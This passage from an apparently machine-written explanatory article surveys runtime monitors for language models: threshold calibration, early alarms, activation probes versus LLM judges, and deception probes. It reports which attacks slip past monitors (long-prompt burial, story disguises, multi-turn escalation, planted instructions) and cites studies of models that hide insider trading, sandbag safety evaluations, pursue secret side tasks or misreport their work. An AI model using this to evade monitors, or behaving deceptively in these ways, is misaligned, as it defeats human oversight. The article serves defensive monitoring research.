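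With 99 safe responses and ε = 10%, the condition allows nine false alarms, since (9 + 1)/100 = 10%. The developers record each response's lowest score and set λ to the tenth lowest of these. If the next safe response comes from the same source as the others, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It sets off an alarm only if it falls in one of the bottom ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. Checking repeatedly during a response doesn't raise this chance, because the calibration already uses each response's lowest score. A limit of 5% requires at least 19 safe responses, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999.

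This guarantee holds on average across calibration sets. One set of 99 responses might produce a threshold with an actual false positive rate of 8%, and another might produce 13%. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version that keeps the rate below ε for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets, but it needs more data and catches fewer of the responses it should flag.

Both versions assume exchangeability, meaning that the calibration responses and the new ones come from the same distribution, so like any calibration on past traffic, they can fail when the traffic changes. Attackers who disguise harmful responses can reduce recall, but they can't break the limit on false alarms, because it covers only safe responses. Schirmer and colleagues can instead calibrate λ to limit missed detections, which e-valuator cannot do. That guarantee is more fragile under attack, because attackers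 influence what the harmful responses look like.

The tests covered two language models' wrong solutions to math problems and two sets of harmful conversations or responses. An article on the method, *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, gives these results for a false-alarm limit of 20%. "Read" is the average share of the response or conversation that the monitor had seen when it raised a correct alarm.

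| Test | CRC Monitor: caught | Read | e-valuator: caught | Read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral 7B | 80% | 35% | 80% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 40% | 76% | 49% |
| FineHarm, harmful responses | 99.5% | 14% | 99.5% | 14% |
| Anthropic's red-teaming conversations | 32% | 26% | 54% | 55% |

In three of the four tests, a threshold on the latest score did about as well as an analysis of the whole series. In the red-teaming conversations, the threshold caught far fewer cases. Its earlier alarms there are less impressive than they look, because each method's average covers only the cases it caught, and a monitor that catches only blatant cases will tend to have an early average.

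The quality of the score mattered more than the statistics. The FineHarm verifier was trained on that dataset to judge unfinished text, while the verifier for the red-teaming conversations was Llama Guard, a general-purpose classifier. Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the mathematics verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, which required no extra computation. With this change, recall at a limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%. They did not test probes on activations, which would require little extra computation, but the calibration works for any score.

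### How early do alarms come?

The fastest published results come from monitors trained on labels for individual tokens. Li and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, FineHarm, from 29,000 prompts and responses. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and a program then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. Their streaming content monitor uses its own language model to read the text. It caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of the tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. On average, it read 18% of a response before stopping it, or roughly 75 words, given that harmful responses averaged about 416 words. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters wrongly flagged just over 2% of harmless responses.

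These figures form a performance profile with tokens as the budget, but they depend heavily on the dataset. In FineHarm, 46% of the sentences in a typical harmful response are harmful, and they are spread evenly throughout. A monitor can stop such a response early because the harm starts early. It would have to read much further if the harmful passage came after three pages of harmless text.

The compute that early stopping saves varies just as much. *SentGuard* (2026) checks the response after each sentence instead of each token. On five benchmarks, stopping harmful responses early saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per response.

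For some failures, no monitor can give much warning. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, so the evidence may not exist until the model writes them. The training therefore rewards the probe if at least one token in an invented item gets a high score, and penalises any high score in a genuine item. On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe found 65% of invented items in long answers at a false positive rate of 10%. The best comparison method based on the model's uncertainty found 39%.

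That 10% false-alarm rate applies to each item. If an answer contains 20 genuine names and dates and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%. The probe could highlight doubtful items for a reader, but it could not sensibly stop a long answer at the first high score. Obeso and colleagues tried stopping on short factual questions and replacing the answer with "I don't know". Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping raised accuracy on the questions it still answered, but reducing invented answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. They consider this impractical for real use.

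Monitors have more time to raise an alarm when they watch agents, because a task can take dozens of steps. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads the text record of an agent's actions and their results, not its activations. After each step, a small recurrent network updates its estimate of the risk that the task will fail within a chosen number of further steps, called the horizon. To limit false alarms to 10%, Huang and colleagues set the threshold from the highest risk estimate in each successful calibration run, using the same ranking argument as the CRC Monitor. The table compares a horizon of three steps with an unlimited one. Lead is the share of the run remaining when the alarm sounds, averaged over all failed runs, with missed failures counted as zero.

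| Benchmark | Recall, three steps | Lead | Recall, unlimited | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

The longer horizon gives much earlier alarms, but it catches fewer failures on three benchmarks. Some of these early alarms may reflect the difficulty of the task more than what the agent has done. Every task in the test data also appears in the training data, so the monitor could learn that certain tasks usually fail. Huang and colleagues did not test the monitor on new tasks. On τ²-Bench, the false positive rate was between 11% and 13% at every horizon, above the 10% limit. This is possible because the limit holds only on average over calibration sets.

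A monitor with high recall can still raise its alarms too late to be useful. One comparison method, which looks for unusual combinations of actions, caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but only 4% to 8% of the run remained when it raised the alarm.

### Early alarms and early correct alarms

An alarm that comes before the harm may be a correct prediction or a mistake that happens to be followed by harm. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 harmful responses, and compared these positions with the points at which three monitors stopped the response. Two of the monitors, one by Li and colleagues and the other a streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, tended to stop the response before any unsafe content had appeared. Fang and colleagues suspect that both react to isolated keywords.

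Their own monitor uses a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a separate guard model. It picks about 32 features that differ most between safe and unsafe examples, adds up their values at each token, and stops the response when the sum passes a threshold. Its stopping points followed roughly the same distribution as the human marks. This doesn't show that it stops each response at the right point, since a monitor could match the overall distribution while stopping some responses too early and others too late.

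A monitor can be right to stop a response before its first unsafe token. Li and colleagues give the example of a response that calls poaching illegal and damaging, continues with "However", and then explains how to do it. Stopping at "However" would have prevented all of the harm. All 300 responses in Fang and colleagues' timing test were harmful, so the test can't show whether the early stops came from real warning signs like this one or from words that are just as common in harmless responses.

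De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, propose a way to distinguish early warning from detection. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flags at most a fixed share of healthy responses, then measure when its first alarm comes relative to the token where the failure begins. They compare this timing with that of random alarms at the same false positive rate, because many random alarms also come early. If a failure begins at token 3,000 of 4,096, a single alarm at a random position has a 73% chance of preceding it.

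One study used linear probes on the activations of three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to detect responses that fall into endless repetition. It trained the probes to respond from 256 tokens before the repetition began. At a false-alarm setting of 5%, probes on Apertus and Llama gave their first alarm before the onset in more than half of the failures they caught, well above the rate for random alarms. The median warning was between 137 and 232 tokens. On Mistral, the median alarm came after the repetition had begun. Simple rules that counted repeated phrases or measured the model's confidence did little better than random alarms on any of the three models.

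AUROC showed almost none of this. On Apertus, a linear probe scored above 0.96 at every layer, but it flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the onset at the best layer as at the worst. A rule that responded only when the text hit the length limit could never give a warning, yet it had a nearly perfect AUROC because every endless repetition hits the limit. Developers who want early alarms therefore have to choose the probe and its layer by timing. When De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes by early warning on validation data, the ranking closely matched their early-warning ranking on test data, whereas a ranking by AUROC matched it only weakly.

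The start of a repetition failure is fairly easy to locate, yet human reviewers still moved between 8% and 26% of the onsets that a language model had marked. The start of harmful text is harder to locate. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests the timing of alarms on 813 unsafe responses in which only the sentence where the harm begins is marked, so an alarm within that sentence could have come before or after the harm. Most training data is even less detailed, with one label for the whole response. *ADTGuard* starts from such labels and estimates, over several rounds of training, where the risk begins in each response. A monitor trained this way can still raise early alarms, but its developers need a separate set of responses with marked onsets to find out whether those alarms are correct warnings or mistakes.

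## Which detections survive at low budgets?

Cutting a monitor's budget affects some kinds of detection much more than others. The most detailed breakdown comes from Kramár and colleagues, who tested probes and prompted Gemini models on five sets of requests for help with cyberattacks and four sets of harmless inputs. The table compares four of these monitors. The first averages a linear probe's scores over all tokens. The second, which they selected for their later experiments, is a probe that passes each token through a small neural network and keeps the highest weighted averages over ten consecutive tokens. The other two are language models that read the text and take far more compute to run. All figures are percentages.

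| | Mean linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 55.4 | 6.1 |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3 | 26.3 | 27.4 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Requests disguised as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 20.7 |
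| **Harmless inputs flagged** | | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Very long ordinary prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Questions about security | 11.4 | 6.7 | 25.5 | 14.1 |
| Conversations about security | 8.2 | 11.5 | 14.8 | 19.7 |

### Openly harmful requests

Probes that need little compute do nearly as well as language models when a short request is openly harmful, such as a question about how to break into a database. The selected probe and Flash each missed 8.58% of these requests, and the mean linear probe missed 13.69%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 431 prompts, in which case the two probes would differ by 22 prompts. On ordinary traffic, the selected probe raised more false alarms than Flash, about 70 per 10,000 short prompts compared with 30. On harmless questions about security, Flash raised twice as many false alarms as the selected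 probe.

Oldfield and colleagues found much the same with Gemma. On 200 plainly harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark, a linear probe missed two and the full polynomial missed none, but the set had no harmless prompts, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. On WildGuardMix, a linear probe reached an F1 of 86.9, compared with 86.6 for GPT-4o mini and 76.9 for Llama Guard 3. The probe had an advantage because, unlike the language models, it was trained on that dataset's labels.

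Zhang and colleagues, who developed Speculative Probing, attribute such results to the probe reusing computation the serving model has already done. A separate guard model has to interpret the prompt from scratch, often with fewer parameters than the serving model.

### A small signal in a long input

The long prompts in the Gemini tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues filled them with code and put the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of these attacks.

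The arithmetic of averaging explains the failure. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and all other tokens score −2. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean is 1.5, which is high enough for an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is

−2 + 7 × 100/900,000 ≈ −1.9992,

which is practically the same as for a harmless prompt. The highest average over ten tokens is 5 in both cases.

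The mean linear probe missed 99.1% of long attacks, even though its token scores contained the signal. Another probe, trained the same way, missed only 1.7%. When in use, it takes the highest value of a moving average of the token scores instead of their overall mean. This change also raised false alarms on long ordinary prompts from 0.5% to 13.6%, the usual drawback of rules that react to a few tokens. The selected probe missed 3.0% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of long ordinary prompts.

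More compute would not have reliably fixed the problem. Flash-Lite, a complete language model, missed 55.4% of the long attacks. Changing the training data did help. An attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 87.88% of the long attacks, while one also trained on long prompts missed 1.34%. Including long prompts made training take 22 times as much compute, but the resulting probe takes no more compute to run.

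The same problem appears at 2,048 tokens in the test with buried personal data. Speculative Probing classified all 100 documents correctly, while a neural network given one averaged vector classified 72 correctly. Zhang and colleagues' version of the Gemini probes, which keeps the highest token scores, also classified all 100 correctly, with a twentieth of the neural network's parameters. Access to individual positions therefore seems to matter more than the drafting layer or the size of the classifier. However, a perfect score on 100 documents is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. The personal data also came from a different collection than the surrounding documents, so a probe could have succeeded partly by detecting a change of style.

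A probe that reads a single vector is sometimes enough. For detecting repetitive reasoning in Qwen3.5 27B, a neural network on the last token's activation was right 88.5% of the time, and Speculative Probing with one step was right 90.5% of the time. The last activation apparently already reflects the repetition by the end of a repetitive text. The gap was wider for detecting a request that contradicts the system prompt, where the neural network was right 81.7% of the time and Speculative Probing 91.3%. An operator can save money with a one-vector probe on some targets, but has to test each target separately.

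### Requests that build up or hide

In the multi-turn attacks, a conversation begins with innocent or ambiguous questions about security and becomes openly malicious over several messages. Flash missed 13.5% of these attacks and the selected probe missed 26.3%, but Flash also flagged more of the harmless security conversations (19.7%, compared with 11.5% for the probe). Flash's lower miss rate is therefore not a clear case for using more compute, because Flash may just be more likely to flag any conversation about hacking. The harmless set is also small. Its percentages fit a total of 61 conversations, so the two monitors differ by only five false alarms.

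Pooling alone is not enough either. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 75.4% of the harmless conversations. A conversation about security has many moments that would look suspicious on their own, so a monitor has to judge what they lead to.

The selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash did, but more harmful requests disguised as stories. Known jailbreaks are published tricks for changing a prompt, such as adding a string of characters to the end. The probe missed 2.4% of them and Flash missed 8.7%. To create the disguised stories, Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to work each attack into a story, and automatically checked that the model's answer was still harmful. The probe missed 42.5% of these and Flash missed 20.7%. A story changes what the whole text seems to be about, whereas a known trick often leaves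 the original request intact inside the prompt.

The gain from the polynomial classifier's later terms also depends on the kind of harm. The average gain is small, but at one layer of Gemma, Oldfield and colleagues found that all five orders together added almost ten percentage points of accuracy over the linear probe in two categories, private information about individuals and social stereotypes. These harms may depend on combinations, such as a person's name and a request for an address, though Oldfield and colleagues did not test that explanation. The two categories also showed the largest gains among many, and the whole test set has only 1,700 prompts, so ten points in one category could be a handful of prompts.

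### Deception

A lie can read exactly like an honest answer, so deception is a natural target for monitors that read activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built an influential linear probe for it in 2025, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe and retest in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The probe's developers told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, with the same factual statement as its response each time. They trained the probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. They withheld the last five tokens of the statement from the probe so that it couldn't simply learn whether the statement was true. The original probe had an AUROC above 0.96 in tests where a model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

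Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984 and averaged 0.689. The lowest score, which is worse than guessing, came from a dataset that pressures models to contradict facts they know. In one example, a model is told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. It answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. The probe may have learned to detect when a model departs from its role, which normally indicates deception but here indicated honesty.

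The wording of the two instructions explained about 71% of the differences in performance among 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. The best single wording reached an average AUROC of 0.721. Picking the best wording for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that requires knowing in advance what kind of lie to expect.

The activations may still contain the relevant information despite these failures. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Readers should treat these scores with some caution, because a probe trained and tested on the same dataset can exploit accidental differences, like the full stops that distinguished AI-written text in an earlier example.

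*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) gives stronger evidence that probes learn the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three other datasets.

| Test | Trained on role-play | Role-play, best directions only | Trained on the test's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an insider trade | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
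| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

On the third dataset, in which a model has to confirm or deny insider trading, the ordinary probe scored 0.874. For the middle column, Yoo and Skapars still fitted the weights on role-play but limited the probe to an average of 8 to 15 directions in activation space. They picked those directions using labelled examples from the same dataset as the test, so the column's scores are possible but more than an operator could expect. When a language model picked 19 directions from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, without any data from the new setting, the AUROC was 0.881 for reporting and 0.662 for underperformance.

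Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, reduced the input even further. They had models answer questions as characters such as a whistleblower or a spin doctor, and found the three directions along which the characters' activations differed most. Probes that read only an activation's position along these three directions transferred better between most pairs of deception and sycophancy datasets than probes on the full activation, though some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. The models had only 3 and 8 billion parameters, and some test sets had as few as 22 examples. Both papers improved detection by reducing the probe's input, so a lack of compute was not what had limited it.

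The most successful recent probes rely on more varied training data. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the text. They trained several probes on this data. The largest is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. In tests where an agent secretly pursues a second task, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks. The best text monitors that could see the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976. Detection improved as the training set grew.

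These probes need slightly more compute than passive probes. After each tool call, the software adds a question, such as whether the agent did anything the user did not ask for, and compares the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The question has to suit the setting. On the benchmark with longer tasks, general questions caused false alarms, so Hollinsworth and colleagues asked directly about a hidden side task.

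In another of their tests, two models give the same denial of having a hidden goal, but developers had trained one of them to have it. The transcripts have the same structure, so a text monitor that knows nothing about the models' training cannot tell which one is lying. The largest probe, which reads activations, could tell with 94% recall at a 3% false positive rate. This is consistent with Gao's proof that activations contain nothing beyond the text, because the ideal reader in that proof may know the model's weights.

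Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their training data is largely artificial and that only 5.5% of it includes reasoning. Their probes are meant to detect statements the model believes are false, so they can miss cases where it misleads someone with true ones. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise a more basic problem that affects all of these results. They argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model that states a falsehood may be lying, mistaken or playing a role, and labeling errors make an AUROC less reliable.

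Deception probes with high AUROCs can still have poor recall at strict thresholds. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested probes on agents that misreport their work, such as one that ran out of permitted searches, deleted nothing, and told the user it had deleted all the emails in question. A probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the cases at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%. This probe read the activations of a separate model that processed the finished transcripts, so it required a second forward pass.

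### Shrinking the false-alarm budget

In each of four audits published in October 2026, Gao set two thresholds before looking at the test results, then measured what the monitor caught at each. Gao based them on scores for harmless cases not used in training. If a case included several attempts at the same task, only the highest harmless score counted. The first threshold was the lowest that gave 95% confidence that at most 5% of new harmless cases would exceed it. The second used the same method with a limit of 10%.

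Certifying a 5% threshold this way takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. The most cautious choice is to set the threshold at the highest score among all m cases. It is too low if more than 5% of all harmless cases would exceed it. For that to happen, every one of the m cases must have come from the remaining 95% or less, which has a probability of at most 0.95ᵐ. Since

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%,

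Bringing the risk below 5% takes at least 59 cases. A 10% limit requires 29 cases, a 1% limit 299 and a 0.1% limit 2,995. The CRC Monitor needs fewer because its guarantee holds only on average across calibration sets, whereas Gao's method gives 95% confidence that the limit holds for the operator's own set.

The table gives the results for monitors that combine activations with text features. The actual false positive rates are in brackets.

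| What the monitor predicts | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | Recall at the 5% setting | Recall at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a conversation is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% (0.7%) | 74.2% (2.3%) |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% (2.4%) | 78.2% (9.1%) |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% (0%) | 57.9% (20.0%) |
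| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

The first two audits lost recall for different reasons. The high-stakes monitor had only 69 calibration cases, so it had to use the highest calibration score as its 5% threshold. That threshold flagged only 0.7% of harmless test cases, so more calibration data would probably have allowed a lower threshold and higher recall. The refusal monitor had plenty of calibration data. For its activation-only version, an uncertified threshold aimed at 5% would have raised recall only from 71.9% to 74.8%. The rest of the loss occurred because harmful and harmless scores overlapped.

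In the third audit, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent reads a tool's output containing a planted instruction, and the monitor has to predict whether the agent will carry it out. Each case consists of ten attempts. One monitor, which averages activations over the whole request, caught none of the 38 positive cases despite an AUROC of 0.92. This is partly because the AUROC ranks single attempts, while recall counts whole cases. A harmless case has ten chances of a high score, which raises the threshold. When Gao regrouped the scores with one attempt per case, the recall of a text-only monitor rose from 5% to 36%, although only 14 positive cases remained.

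With so few positive cases, the result is compatible with a true recall of up to about 9%, which would still be poor. A monitor that read only the text did no better, and at the 5% setting it caught two cases, the same as the main activation monitor. At the 10% setting, the main monitors each flagged between 18.7% and 20% of harmless cases. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the activation monitor would have raised this many false alarms less than 0.2% of the time, so the data had evidently shifted.

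In the fourth audit, the test runs contained 2,237 scored actions, but the calibration data included only 23 independent harmless task templates. No threshold could be certified, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao warns against treating its false positive rate of zero as a success.

Gao does not conclude that activation monitors fail in general. The four audits are case studies, not a random sample. The two on agents used one layer of one small model, and none measured the cost of human review. Activations were most useful at the strictest setting. For high-stakes conversations, adding them to text features raised recall from 37.7% to 64.2% at the 5% setting. At the 10% setting, recall rose only from 66.6% to 74.2%, a gain within the range of chance.

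After the main results were known, Gao tried training a probe specifically for strict thresholds on refusals, with mixed results. Training for false positive rates up to 10% raised recall at the 10% setting from 77.8% to 81.1%, but a version for the 5% setting reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

### Which losses would a larger budget repair?

The losses have several causes, and extra compute at run time addresses only some of them.

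| Cause | Example | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | A mean hides a short attack in a long prompt | Keep the highest local scores, and set the threshold on long prompts |
| Training data | A deception probe learns signs specific to role-play | More varied examples |
| Too few calibration cases | 23 harmless cases cannot certify a 10% limit | More independent harmless cases |
| Too little computation | A story disguises the request | Possibly a language model as a second check |
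| Evidence not yet available | An agent has not yet chosen its next action | More tokens, which means a later verdict |

The best evidence that compute matters comes from requests disguised as stories, where Flash missed half as many as the selected probe. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which costs more than Flash, missed 33.9%. Kramár and colleagues also tested a version of the selected probe that keeps each head's highest single score instead of averaging over ten tokens. This version missed 23.0% and cost almost the same to run, but it flagged 12.8% of harmless security questions instead of 6.7%. Changing the pooling rule and accepting more false alarms may therefore provide part of the apparent benefit of using a language model.

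A more elaborate probe can be worse if its training data is too narrow. Zhang and colleagues took safety probes trained on one dataset and tested them on another, WildGuardMix. The probe that keeps the highest token scores fell from 80.5% to 69.0% accuracy, no better than a neural network that reads a single vector. Two-step Speculative Probing scored 78.2% on the original dataset and 79.0% on WildGuardMix.

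The monitor misses some cases because it reads the activations too early. In 31 of the 82 cases in Gao's audit of planted instructions, the agent obeyed in some attempts and not in others. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the outcome was still partly undecided when the monitor read the activations, and no amount of computation at that point could have fully predicted it. A monitor that waits until the agent has written its next command would have better evidence.

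A developer can look for the cause of missed detections by starting with the test that needs the least compute. Suppose a probe misses 100 harmful requests in a labelled set. Recombining the saved token scores with a different pooling rule takes almost no compute and might recover 50 of them at the same false positive rate. Retraining the probe on similar examples and testing it on new ones might recover another 30. The operator then has good reason to run a language model on more traffic if it catches 15 of the remaining 20, but not if it catches only 5.
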